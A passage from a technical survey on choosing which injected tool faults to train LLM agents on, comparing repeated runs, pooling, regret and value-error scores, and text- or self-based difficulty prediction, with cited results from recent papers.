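| Multi-step questions, 8 billion | 35.7 | 48.5 | 49.5 | 50.6 |
| Multi-step questions, 14 billion | 42.2 | 51.2 | 53.0 | 54.0 |
| Function calling, 8 billion | 28.0 | 43.5 | 44.2 | 46.2 |
| Function calling, 14 billion | 33.6 | 46.1 | 46.6 | 48.0 |

In some of the function-calling tasks, a function the agent needs is missing, which is the closest thing here to a fault. The smaller model scored 31.0% on those tasks after GRPO and 34.4% after TRACE.

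Zou and colleagues also switched each stage off in turn, using the 8-billion model on multi-step questions:

| Complete rollouts | Restarts | Mixed groups | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | 42.8% | 49.5% |
| Chosen | Equal | 49.1% | 49.8% |
| Equal | Chosen | 47.3% | 50.0% |
| Chosen | Chosen | 52.3% | 50.6% |

Both stages help, but the one that produced more mixed groups by itself raised accuracy by 0.2 points less. That small difference may be chance, but the table still gives little reason to treat the share of mixed groups as a measure of learning.

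The return is small partly because uniform groups don't harm the update beyond leaving fewer groups to average over. Raising the share of useful groups from 26.8% to 60.6% gives a batch of the same size about 2.3 times as many of them, which reduces the random error in the average by about a third. The update becomes less noisy, but its direction stays roughly the same.

Mixed groups also differ in how useful they are for training. The proof that TRACE's division beats equal shares assumes that every mixed group gives an update of the same average squared size, so a group with one lucky success counts as much as one in which the successful rollouts share a useful tactic. Balancing successes and failures within groups doesn't solve this. In *Train Less, Learn More* (2026), discarding surplus correct answers until the two were equal lowered accuracy from 34.5% to 33.2%.

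A rule that seeks mixed results can hold training back. *Where to Start, How to Move* (2026) used Thompson sampling to choose how far into a function-calling task each rollout should begin, favouring points where some of a group of 16 rollouts were likely to succeed and others to fail. Training kept returning to late starting points. A simpler rule moved the start earlier whenever the agent succeeded often enough, so the agent attempted the whole task increasingly often. Similarly, a rule for choosing faults could keep picking a mild timeout that still gives mixed results over the severe one the agent has to learn to handle.

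The benefit is easier to see in compute than in accuracy. On multi-step questions, TRACE reached 49.7% with a budget of 1,024 rollouts per step, while TreePO needed 2,048 to reach 49.4% or 49.5%. *Train Less, Learn More* similarly reports nearly the same accuracy as GRPO with about half the compute for a small maths model. When each rollout takes dozens of tool calls, halving the number of rollouts is worthwhile even if the final agent is hardly better.

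### When a fault is unlike its family

Pooling assumes that faults in the same family have similar pass rates, but sometimes they don't. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) tested five agents on 12 types of fault, with ten scenarios per type. Four types form a family of tool failures: timeouts, server errors, refused permissions and changed data formats. To pass, an agent had to notice the problem and avoid inventing an answer. The agent built on a Llama model passed 3, 8, 5 and 10 of the ten scenarios, while every other agent passed 9 or 10 on all four types.

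A trainer who pooled the Llama agent's results completely would estimate a 65% pass rate for every fault type and expect 97% of groups of eight runs to contain both passes and failures. But the agent handled changed formats every time, so most groups for that fault would probably be uniform. For timeouts, the pooled estimate would be more than double the observed 30%. Borrowing results from other agents would be even worse, since all of them passed every timeout scenario.

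The usual reply is to pool only as far as the family's own results justify. If the Llama agent had the same true pass rate on all four fault types, chance alone would give the observed rates a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. The actual standard deviation is 31 points. A standard calculation turns that excess into a prior worth about two runs, so ten runs on a fault easily outweigh it. The estimated pass rates are then 36% for timeouts and 94% for changed formats. The DeepSeek agent passed 10, 10, 9 and 10 runs on the four types. That spread is no larger than chance would produce, so the prior could count for hundreds of runs. Four types are too few to estimate these weights precisely, but the difference between the two agents is large enough to be useful.

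This protects only faults that the trainer runs. An untried fault that pooling wrongly marks as hopeless may never get the runs that would correct the mistake. *Where to Start, How to Move* guards against this by giving a tenth of its choices to the options with the fewest results. In a training run the size of Pu and colleagues', a tenth of each step is 288 rollouts, or 36 groups of eight. At that rate, all 200 of the shop agent's faults would get a first trial on one task within six steps.

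## Scoring faults by regret and value error

Repeated runs and pooled sampling both estimate how often the agent passes under each fault. Supporters of a third view would instead score each fault by its regret, meaning how much better the agent could do. They add that the trainer can get this score from a single rollout by comparing its result with the forecast of a value function, a model that predicts the reward still to come.

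### What regret measures

For a policy π and a fault f,

regret(π, f) = U(π*, f) − U(π, f)

Here U is the expected return and π* is the best possible policy under that fault. With a pass-or-fail check, regret is the best achievable pass rate minus the current pass rate, p. If the best policy would always get past the fault, regret is 1 − p.

Regret excludes impossible faults because it subtracts the agent's result from the best achievable one. If the shop's cancellation tool never comes back and no other tool can cancel an order, the best policy fails as often as the current one, so regret is zero. A fault that makes every agent fail half the time by chance also has zero regret, although its learnability is as high as possible. Regret puts far more weight than learnability on hard but survivable faults. A fault that the agent survives 5% of the time, but could always survive, has a regret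 of 0.95 and a learnability of only 0.05.

The idea comes from unsupervised environment design, in which a teacher program chooses practice levels for a student that plays games or walks through mazes. The teacher looks for levels with high regret, and the student trains to reduce it. Dennis and colleagues proved in 2020 that if the two reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone, the student can solve every solvable level. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues explain in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) that the proof holds only if solving a level always earns more reward than failing one. But in complex tasks nobody knows the best policy for each level, so trainers have to approximate regret.

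### How trainers approximate it

PAIRED, proposed by Dennis and colleagues, trains a second agent, the antagonist, and estimates regret by subtracting the student's return from the antagonist's. If the antagonist passes 80% of the time under a fault and the student 30%, the estimated regret is 0.5. An impossible fault scores zero because both agents fail, but so does a survivable fault that neither has learned to handle. The method also requires a second set of rollouts.

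Later methods did without the antagonist. Prioritised Level Replay (2021) generates random levels, scores them, and keeps the high scorers in a buffer for further training. ACCEL (2022) also makes small changes to high-scoring levels to produce new ones. Both usually rely on one of two scores, which use the value function's forecast V(s_t) at each step t:

positive value loss = average over t of max(0, A_t), where A_t = δ_t + γλ δ_(t+1) + (γλ)² δ_(t+2) + …

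maximum Monte Carlo = average over t of (R_max − V(s_t))

The term δ_t is the reward at step t plus γ times the next forecast, minus the current forecast. The constants γ and λ reduce the weight of later steps, and R_max is the highest return the agent has ever achieved on that level. Suppose the shop agent's cancellation tool times out once and the agent recovers. With γ and λ set to 1, a run with four forecasts might look like this:

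| Point in the run | Forecast | Next forecast or final reward | δ | Sum of δ from here on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.30 | −0.30 | +0.40 |
| After the timeout | 0.30 | 0.50 | +0.20 | +0.70 |
| After a lookup shows the order is still open | 0.50 | 0.90 | +0.40 | +0.50 |
| After the second attempt works | 0.90 | 1 | +0.10 | +0.10 |

Positive value loss is the average of the last column, 0.425. Maximum Monte Carlo is also 0.425, since R_max is 1. If the agent instead gives up after the lookup, the last forecast is 0.20 and the reward is 0. Every sum is then negative, so positive value loss is zero. Maximum Monte Carlo is 0.60 if the agent has passed under this fault before and −0.40 if it never has.

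Both scores would make sense if the value function were accurate. The forecast at the start of a run would then equal the agent's success rate, p. Each success would add 1 − p to positive value loss and each failure would add nothing, so the average would be p(1−p), which is the learnability. Once the agent had passed at least once, maximum Monte Carlo would equal 1 − p, which is the regret of a survivable fault.

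### What *No Regrets* found

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tested whether the scores behave this way in practice. Their main environment was JaxNav, in which a simulated robot steers around obstacles using laser range readings. They took an agent trained with Prioritised Level Replay and collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly over success rates from 0% to 100%. They reran the agent on these levels in ten parallel copies and compared the average scores with success rate and learnability.

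Maximum Monte Carlo had no correlation with learnability and a slight one with success rate. Positive value loss had a weak correlation with learnability, but it varied so much that levels the agent had already mastered scored as high as useful ones. The training buffers, averaged over the whole of training, showed the same problem:

| Levels | Mean learnability (maximum 0.25) | Mean success rate |
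|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.01 | 69% |
| Prioritised Level Replay, positive value loss | 0.01 | 85% |
| Prioritised Level Replay, maximum Monte Carlo | 0.02 | 84% |
| ACCEL, positive value loss | 0.01 | 94% |
| ACCEL, maximum Monte Carlo | 0.01 | 97% |
| Chosen by measured learnability | 0.22 | 59% |

Methods meant to find high-regret levels had filled their buffers mostly with solved ones. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the value function was the cause, because the robot sees too little of its surroundings to forecast well. The formulas support this explanation. If the value function forecasts V at the start and the true pass rate is p, positive value loss there averages p(1 − V), and maximum Monte Carlo gives 1 − V. A mastered level with a forecast of 0.60 therefore scores 0.40 on both, while a level with a 50% pass rate and an accurate forecast scores only 0.25 on positive value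 loss.

Their alternative, Sampling for Learnability, scores levels without the value function. By default, it runs the agent on 5,000 random levels every 50 training steps, computes p(1−p) for each, and trains on a mixture of the top 1,000 and fresh random levels. To compare methods, they drew 10,000 solvable levels, found the ones where each trained agent did worst, and ran that agent on them again. Sampling for Learnability did better than the regret-based methods on these levels in single-robot JaxNav and in Minigrid, a set of grid mazes. It also did better in JaxNav with several robots and in XLand-Minigrid, a grid world with changing rules and goals.

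The experiment also supports using regret as a score. In single-robot JaxNav, a version that scored levels by 1 − p and drew only solvable ones was the only method to match Sampling for Learnability. Without the restriction to solvable levels, it did badly because it mostly chose impossible ones. People who inject faults can often apply this restriction because they know whether the agent can get past each fault. For example, a tool made to time out only once will work on the next call. However, they still need repeated runs to estimate p.

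Those runs took little time in the mazes. In Minigrid, scoring took 2.2 seconds of a 37.9-second training cycle, because the simulator ran up to 25,000 levels in parallel on one graphics processor. The shop agent's rollouts are too long to score this quickly. *No Regrets* gives good reason to distrust scores built on a poor value function, but its remedy requires the long runs that such scores were meant to avoid.

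### Attempts to repair the approximation

*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026) cites the findings as the reason for using learnability to choose game levels. Mead and colleagues instead propose a new approximation, maximised negative advantage. They point out that positive value loss rewards runs that went better than forecast, but a hard level should produce runs that go worse.

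The simplest form of their score takes the highest forecast from each point onwards, subtracts the return that followed, and averages these gaps. In the shop agent's failed run, the forecasts were 0.60, 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20, and the reward was 0. The gaps are therefore 0.60, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.20, which average 0.45. The successful run scores zero because it ended at its highest point. The reasoning is that in a deterministic environment an agent could repeat the same actions to return to the point with the highest forecast, so an accurate forecast there is a lower limit on what the best policy could achieve. That argument is weaker for tool-using agents, since Kraishan found that fault-free runs of the same task often end in different states.

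An overoptimistic value function would also give impossible levels high scores, so Mead and colleagues set the score to zero for any level the agent has never solved. In ordinary Minigrid mazes, their score beat both older scores with both Prioritised Level Replay and ACCEL. The difference was larger in mazes with a locked door, where few random levels force the agent to find the key. Prioritised Level Replay did extremely poorly in these mazes with the old scores and far better with the new one. Sampling for Learnability also did poorly, perhaps because it uses only the outcome of a run. Faults can resemble the locked door, since many affect a run only if the agent happens to call the broken tool.

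Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, address the teacher instead of the score. PAIRED's guarantee applies only if training settles at an equilibrium, and nothing ensures that it will. Their method, NCC, works from a list of levels:

1. It gives every level a probability and scores all of them with the current policy.
2. It trains the agent on levels drawn with those probabilities.
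3. It moves probability towards high-scoring levels, with a bonus for keeping the probabilities spread out so that no single level takes over.

When the score is regret and the list is fixed, they prove that training reaches a policy that small changes can't improve by more than a chosen tolerance, even after the teacher has adapted to it. The proof doesn't cover learnability.

Their experiments again suggest that regret works when the trainer knows it. In Minigrid, where they could compute regret exactly, it produced by far the most robust agent on worst-case levels. In XLand-Minigrid, they had to use positive value loss instead, and learnability did best. NCC also has to rescore the whole list at every step, which brings back the burden of repeated screening unless one rollout per fault is enough.

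Even exact regret is an awkward guide for GRPO. A survivable fault with a 1% pass rate has a regret of 0.99, close to the maximum, but it seldom produces a mixed group. Sorting faults by regret would therefore rank highest the ones that most often waste a group.

### Regret that no training removes

Regret can also stay high after the agent has learned everything it can, a problem that Beukman and colleagues named regret stagnation in 2024. Monette and colleagues describe a level with returns between 0 and 1 on which no agent can get more than 0.7. If regret is measured against the maximum return of 1, it never falls below 0.3, and the teacher keeps choosing the level.

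If randomness is the cause, a strict definition of regret avoids the problem, because the best policy would also average 0.7. In practice, trainers often use the best single run as the reference, as in Maximum Monte Carlo and the regret estimate in the proof for NCC, which subtracts the average return from the highest. If a fault randomly ruins half of all runs, one lucky success would keep the estimated regret at 0.5 permanently.

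Hidden information causes stagnation even when the trainer knows the exact regret. Suppose the shop's cancellation tool times out while the order lookup is also down. Under fault A, the cancellation never went through and the agent must try again. Under fault B, it did go through, and a second attempt triggers a fee that makes the run fail the final check. The agent sees the same messages in both cases. If it tries again with probability q, it passes with probability q under A and 1 − q under B. A policy made for either fault alone would always pass, so the two regrets are 1 − q and q, and no amount of training can bring their sum below 1. If the trainer scored faults by learnability instead, the score would fall to zero as soon as the agent settled on one response, and the trainer would move on to other faults.

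### Adding a value function to a language-model agent

GRPO keeps no value function, so a trainer who wants value errors has to add one. Gao, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Curriculum Learning for Efficient LLM Post-Training*, did this for maths questions. At each training step, *Prompt Curriculum Learning* proceeds as follows:

1. It draws 2,048 candidate questions.
2. The value model reads each question once and predicts the current policy's average reward.
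3. The policy answers the 512 questions with predictions closest to 50%, 16 times each.
4. The results update the policy, and the value model then learns to reduce the squared difference between its prediction and the average reward on each question.

The value model adds little computation because it reads only the question and learns from rollouts already generated for training. Its predictions were about as accurate as estimates from three rollouts per question. It found questions of medium difficulty 12.1 times faster than rollouts did on one set of maths problems and 16.9 times faster on another. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on the selected questions reached 83.4% on a maths test in 14.0 hours, compared with 83.0% in 29.2 hours for GRPO on unselected questions. *Actor-Curator* (2026), which chooses problems by how much they improve the policy, later outperformed this method with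 a 3-billion-parameter model over 100 training steps.

Although this method has a value model, it selects questions by learnability. It minimises value error but never uses it to score a question. It would also need changes before it could score faults. A fault such as a timeout at the thirtieth tool call does not appear in the customer's request, so the value model would give the same forecast for a task under all 200 faults. The trainer could add a description of the fault to the value model's input but not to the agent's. Otherwise, the value model would have to read the run itself, as positive value loss requires.

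### Forecasting the result partway through a run

A value function that reads unfinished runs could also save compute by letting the trainer stop them early. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a run on the benchmark's command-line projects averaged 262.5 model calls, 94 minutes of model time and $48 across 15 models, or about $23 without the most expensive model. The first hour of the three-hour limit accounted for 18% of the spending and the last for 51%, so stopping every run after an hour would have saved about 82% of the money. But 42% of the successes came after the first hour, and a useful forecast would have to recognise most of those later successes before they happened.

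Current value functions may not be good enough for this. Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Rollout Ends*, tested forecasts on 500 real software bugs. Each method judged unfinished attempts and picked the most promising of eight. One was a critic, a value function that other researchers had trained on runs by different coding agents. The method that Yao and colleagues propose, Contextual Early Reward, asks a language model to write a weighted checklist for the task and to grade the attempts against it. After 40 turns, the attempts they picked solved these shares of the bugs:

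| Way of choosing | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 58.6% | 64.5% |
| Trained critic | 58.4% | 64.0% |
| Contextual Early Reward | 65.2% | 70.2% |
| Perfect choice among eight | 76.2% | 78.6% |

The critic did no better than chance, which Yao and colleagues attribute to the change of agent and of the software around it. A value function borrowed from another setup may therefore be unreliable. Faults could have a similar effect, since they fill a run with messages that were rare in the value function's training data.

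They also trained a 9-billion-parameter model without any final check. A stronger model wrote checklists from earlier runs with known results, and training then stopped every run at 40 turns and used the checklist grade as the reward. The trained agent solved 51.6% of test problems, compared with 49.7% after training on complete runs, and the training used 52.7% fewer tokens, not counting the earlier runs needed to write the checklists. The grades agreed with the final check on only 60.9% of pairs of runs (guessing would give 50%), so a rough forecast can apparently serve as a training reward, but it is less clear that it could rank faults. Stopping at 40 turns also misses any fault that occurs later, though it may suit one that occurs early and takes only a few turns to repair.

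### When the value function is wrong about the fault

The main advantage of value error is its lower cost. It needs one rollout per fault instead of eight, so screening the shop's 200 faults at $48 a run costs about $9,700 instead of $77,000. Training the value model and applying it to each run cost extra.

A single result, however, mixes the agent's inconsistency with the forecaster's mistakes. If the forecast is V and the true pass rate is p, the expected squared error is

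p(1−p) + (p − V)²

The first part is learnability and the second is the error in the forecast. For familiar faults with accurate forecasts, the second part is close to zero and the score is a reasonable guide. For an unfamiliar fault, the forecast error can be the larger part. Suppose a new fault is impossible for the agent to overcome, but the value function still forecasts a 70% chance of success. The squared error is 0.49, almost twice the maximum of 0.25 for a fault with an accurate forecast, so the trainer would choose the impossible fault first.

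Training the value model on more runs with that fault would correct the forecast, but only after the trainer had paid for those runs. Positive value loss avoids this mistake when λ is 1, since failed runs score zero, but it overrates mastered faults whose forecasts are too low. Setting the score to zero for any fault the agent has never solved would also exclude the impossible fault. After a single rollout, though, this rule would have a 95% chance of excluding a survivable fault with a 5% pass rate.

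## Predicting difficulty without running the agent

With the methods so far, a trainer learns about a fault mainly by running the agent under it. Supporters of a fourth view argue that a trainer can skip most of the runs by predicting roughly how hard a task and fault will be together from a description of both. Krsteski and Meyer calculate their 25-fold saving for 100 tasks. Running each task ten times at 100,000 tokens a run takes 100 million tokens, while their predictor needs about 4 million, or 40,000 per prediction. At that rate, scoring the shop agent's 200 faults on one task would take 8 million tokens instead of 160 million.

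A trainer can predict a task's difficulty in four ways. They can ask a language model how hard the task looks, ask the agent to estimate its chance of success, or fit a small model to measurable features of the text. They can also use item response theory, a method from educational testing that places agents and tasks on one scale. Many text-based predictors learn to reproduce the difficulty scores it produces.

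### One scale for agents and faults

The simplest version of item response theory, the Rasch model, gives each agent an ability θ and each task a difficulty β:

P(success) = σ(θ − β), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

An agent whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. One more point of ability raises the chance to 73%, and two more points raise it to 88%. *CWE-bench* (2026) fits the model to the results of agents that attempted each of 250 security tasks four times. On the task of median difficulty, the predicted chances for three tiers of agents are 77%, 61% and 42%. On a task one point harder, the formula gives 55%, 37% and 21%.

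The model can account for faults if β is the task's difficulty plus an amount for the fault. The pooled estimates for the shop agent do the same calculation by multiplying odds, since multiplying odds means adding their logarithms. Learnability is highest where θ equals β, so a trainer who knew both could pick faults for which β matches θ.

Estimating these numbers requires results from agent runs, however. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) needed 12 models for stable difficulty estimates on 25 benchmarks. Running 12 agents once on each of the shop's 200 faults would take 2,400 rollouts, more than the 1,600 needed to run a single agent eight times on each fault. Item response theory therefore saves runs only if other people have already published results, or if something else predicts β for new faults.

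An agent's ability takes fewer runs to estimate. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) splits it into one number for the language model and one for the scaffold, the software around the model. For 30 new combinations of the two, adding the numbers predicted ability with an average error of 0.79 points before any of them was run. Estimates based on runs of randomly chosen tasks needed about ten tasks to match that accuracy. An error of 0.79 would still turn a true pass rate of 50% into a prediction of 69% or 31%.

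Under the Rasch model, a smaller, cheaper agent could also stand in for the one in training, but only if the same faults are hard for both. Suppose the small agent passes 20% of the time under a fault, and the main agent's ability is 1.5 points higher. The main agent should then pass 53% of the time. The estimate is too uncertain to use when the small agent never passes. Eight failures in eight runs could easily come from a pass rate of 1% or of 20%, which would put the main agent's pass rate anywhere between 4% and 53%.

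*Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (2026) uses a stand-in more cautiously. The stand-in, a model about as able as the one in training or slightly weaker, attempts each problem several times, and the trainer drops the problems the stand-in solves too often. The model in training then attempts the rest before the final selection. The second round seems wise, since *LEGO-RL* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, compares four task pools and concludes that a task's difficulty depends on the model attempting it.

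### What a text-based predictor can recover

Krsteski and Meyer collected the results of 497 agents on 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks, including coding, web navigation, function calling and mathematics. They fitted the Rasch model to these results and then trained a predictor to recover each task's difficulty from information available before any run:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads descriptions of the task, its environment and the possible actions, and writes up to about 4,000 tokens of reasoning about them.
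2. Five smaller models read this reasoning. At each token, they compute the entropy H = −Σ p(v) log p(v), where p(v) is the probability the model gives to v as the next token. Entropy is zero when the model is certain what comes next and grows as more tokens become plausible.
3. An embedding model turns the reasoning into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
4. A linear model combines all this with the length and structure of the description and details of the benchmark.

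The measure of success was Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the predicted and true orders agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. Difficulty was measured relative to other tasks in the same benchmark, so the predictor could not score well just by ranking one benchmark's tasks as harder than another's.

| Information available to the predictor | Familiar benchmarks | Unseen benchmark |
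|---|---|---|
| Length of the description | 0.086 | 0.101 |
| Embedding | 0.107 | 0.017 |
| Entropy, from one model | 0.193 | 0.137 |
| Everything combined | 0.399 | 0.225 |

A benchmark counted as familiar if the predictor had trained on other tasks from it. Entropy was the most useful single source, and its rise and fall through the text added information beyond its average. Krsteski and Meyer also compared ways of combining the features, using slightly smaller training sets and larger test groups. In that comparison, the linear model scored 0.454 on familiar benchmarks. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, did best there, at 0.475, but reached only 0.130 on unseen ones. Plain linear regression did best on unseen benchmarks, at 0.295, but the standard deviation between them was 0.23, so a trainer who moves to a new environment can't count on the average result.

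Even a correlation of 0.399 is a weak guide to faults of medium difficulty. Suppose that predicted and true difficulties follow bell curves with this correlation, and that a trainer divides the faults into thirds by predicted difficulty. About 51% of the faults in the predicted hardest third belong there, and 17% belong in the easiest third. But only 36% of those in the predicted middle third belong there, compared with 33% for a random choice. If the agent passes half the time on faults of medium difficulty, the predictor hardly helps to find them. It is more useful for removing the easiest and hardest faults, or for an agent so weak or so strong that the faults it passes half the time are among the easiest or the hardest.

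A large gap between predicted and measured difficulty can also reveal a broken task. Krsteski and Meyer give two examples from an OpenAI audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. One task, whose description was missing information, was 1.41 standard deviations harder than predicted, and another, which was probably in the models' training data, was 0.56 standard deviations easier. Similarly, a fault that is much harder than predicted might be impossible to overcome, though the trainer sees the gap only after running the agent.

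### Why a constant guess can look accurate

Many studies of prediction report the area under the curve, or AUC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5. When the results come from many agents, Krsteski and Meyer show that AUC can be high even if the predictor knows nothing about the tasks. For a success by agent a on task t and a failure by agent a′ on task t′,

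AUC = P(θ_a − θ_a′ > β̂_t − β̂_t′)

where β̂ is the predicted difficulty. If the predictor gives every task the same difficulty, the right-hand side of the comparison is zero and the AUC depends only on the agents. For example, suppose a strong agent passes 80% of the time on every task and a weak one 20%. Most successes then come from the strong agent and most failures from the weak one, so a constant guess has an AUC of 0.80.

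On their data, a constant guess scored 0.715. Giving every task the average difficulty of its benchmark scored 0.806, although this can't rank tasks within a benchmark. The true fitted difficulties scored 0.937, so the useful range is much narrower than the usual 0.5 to 1.

The results of Ge and colleagues should be judged against that narrower range. They predicted task difficulty on four coding benchmarks from embeddings and from a language model's grades on 15 criteria, such as how much specialist knowledge a task requires. Their baseline predicts each agent's average success rate for every task, which treats all tasks as equally difficult.

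| AUC on new tasks | Constant difficulty | Text features | Difficulty fitted to all results |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.841 | 0.945 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.918 |
| GSO (speeding up software) | 0.718 | 0.787 | 0.916 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.792 | 0.932 |

The text features close 30% to 54% of the gap between a constant guess and the fitted difficulties. This is a real gain, but much smaller than an AUC of 0.841 alone suggests. When Ge and colleagues held out a whole benchmark, the best predictor scored 0.696 on SWE-bench Pro (baseline 0.571) and 0.743 on GSO (baseline 0.637).

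A trainer with one agent doesn't face this problem, because all the runs have the same θ and a constant guess gets an AUC of 0.5. The better test for fault selection is therefore AUC on the trainer's own agent, or rank correlation.

### Asking a language model to rate difficulty

Asking a language model how difficult a task is takes the least compute, but the best-known result is discouraging. In *Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments*, Tabib and Deedar (2025) asked GPT-4o to sort 1,825 LeetCode programming problems into easy, medium and hard. It agreed with the site's labels 37.75% of the time, barely above the 33% expected from random answers, and called 321 of the 385 hard problems easy. LightGBM, a standard method that combines many decision trees, reached 86% agreement using features of the problems.

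The comparison was unequal because LightGBM received each problem's input-size limits and acceptance rate, the share of submitted solutions that pass, while Tabib and Deedar removed these figures from GPT-4o's prompt. An acceptance rate is a measured pass rate, and it was among the most influential features. A trainer has no such figure for a fault that no agent has attempted, so the 86% overstates how well prediction would work for such faults. GPT-4o also dates from 2024.

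Newer tests suggest that the form of the question matters a good deal. *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) asked several models what percentage of school pupils would solve a maths problem. The correlations with real results were between −0.139 and 0.137. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) did better by having models decide which of two exam questions was harder. A Bradley–Terry model then turned the choices into scores, using the same curve as the Rasch model:

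P(question i judged harder than question j) = σ(b_i − b_j)

With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, the scores for questions from the US medical licensing exam had a rank correlation with real difficulty of 0.384 after five comparisons per question and 0.424 after 40, so the first five gave most of the benefit. Making five comparisons for each of the shop's 200 faults would take at most 1,000 short calls and no tool use.

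Both sets of exam results concern people, and difficulty for people is an unreliable guide to difficulty for agents. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026), written from experience of reviewing benchmark tasks, notes that an interactive text menu can completely stall an agent, though people find it simple. A judge with good general knowledge may therefore rank faults in the wrong order for a particular agent. Ge and colleagues partly avoid this problem by using a language model only to grade features of the task, and weighting those features with a regression on real agents' results. On SWE-bench Verified, the grades alone gave an AUC of 0.840, almost as high as grades and embeddings together.

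### Asking the agent for its own chances

The agent might predict its own failures better than an outside judge would. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to forecast their success on 1,140 short Python tasks before attempting them. All the models were overconfident, but most did better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they could solve from those they couldn't. Larger and newer models were generally no better at this, although Claude models showed some improvement.

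*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 100 long tasks from SWE-bench Pro. Before the run, the forecasting agent could read the code but not change or execute it. After the run, a second agent built on the same model reviewed the proposed solution.

| Model | Actual success | Forecast before the run | AUC before | Estimate after the run | AUC after |
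|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 0.62 | 73% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 0.53 | 77% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 0.64 | 61% | 0.55 |

The most quoted result, an expected success rate of 77% against an actual 22%, comes from Gemini's review of finished work. Its forecasts before the run were even worse. Each AUC comes from a single model, so differences in ability between agents can't inflate it. But with 100 tasks the estimates are imprecise, and the 95% interval for the AUC of GPT's forecasts before the run is 0.50 to 0.75.

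The table shows two separate failings. Forecasts can be too high or too low overall, which is bad calibration, or they can put tasks in the wrong order, which is bad ranking and does more harm to selection. Suppose the shop agent forecasts 95%, 90%, 80% and 70% for four faults, and the true pass rates are 80%, 50%, 20% and 5%. The forecasts are far too high, and a trainer who picked the one closest to 50% would get the fault with a 5% pass rate. But the order is correct, so the trainer could learn from a few rollouts that a forecast of 90% means a pass rate of about 50%.

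Kaddour and colleagues show how easy this repair can be. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve that converts stated probabilities into realistic ones. For GPT's reviews, it cut the average gap between stated and actual success rates from 0.42 to 0.01. Because the curve always rises, it doesn't change the order of the tasks, so the AUC stays at 0.58. No rescaling could make Gemini's forecasts useful, because they gave almost every task the same 99%.

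Experience can have a similar effect. Barkan and colleagues offered models nine paid coding contracts, one after another, with a penalty for failure, and let them see their earlier results. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to turn down about half the contracts, which was the right proportion, but became no better at telling which ones it could complete.

*Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (2026) warns that a predictor can have a low average error and still put items in the wrong order. If the agent's average pass rate is 35%, a forecast of 35% for every fault is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between them.

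Asking a model about effort or ability may give a better ranking than asking about confidence. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models rate their effort, ability and confidence on 38 kinds of task. Effort and ability usually predicted failure better than confidence did, though mostly when models gave the ratings after answering. In a smaller test, models considered one of these qualities before deciding whether to answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 28.2% of hard questions right when it had to answer them all. Of the questions it chose to answer, it got 35.2% right after considering its confidence and 39.4% after considering the effort required. Llama 3.3 70B gained about one percentage point from considering confidence and less from considering effort.

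### Training the agent to forecast failure

These models had no special training in forecasting. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained an agent with 7 billion parameters to state, at every step, the probability that the whole run would succeed. GRPO already runs the agent several times on each task, so the results supply the correct answers at no extra cost. If the agent states a probability c and the run ends with the result Y (1 or 0), the extra reward is

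1 − (c − Y)²

Like a value function, the agent minimizes its expected squared error by forecasting the true chance of success. The training reward also included terms to encourage a readable format and to keep the forecasts from bunching together.

Hathidara trained the agent in ALFWorld, a simulated household, using six runs of each of four tasks per iteration. Across four versions of the reward, training reduced the average gap between stated and actual success rates from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115. Much of that reduction came from the agent learning to expect failure, since it completed only about a fifth of its tasks both before and after training. Its estimates also became better at separating successes from failures. At the first step, before the environment had responded, AUC rose from 0.562 to between 0.642 and 0.700.

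The gain was in recognising which tasks would fail. Among attempts at the same task, the forecast at the first step was still no better than chance. Comparing tasks is more useful for choosing what to train on, because the trainer needs a task's pass rate, not the outcome of one attempt. The trained agent also provides this forecast after one step instead of dozens. The evidence is still thin, since it comes from a small model in a text game, with one training run per version of the reward. *DARE* (2026) instead trains a difficulty estimator alongside the agent.

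### When the agent can't see the fault coming

At the first step, the shop agent reads the same customer request whether the cancellation tool will work, time out or disappear. The forecast it makes there is therefore the same for a task under all 200 faults, however well it has learned to judge tasks.

Forecasts based on a model's internal activations have the same limit, because a forecast that uses only the customer's request can't tell two faults apart. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of these activations, to predict whether the model's first attempt at a coding task would pass. The probe had an AUC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found weaker signals when the model reasons at length, with an AUC of 0.64 for a linear probe in one such test.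 *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) argues that probes of this kind largely detect the difficulty of the problem. They may still help a trainer choose tasks.

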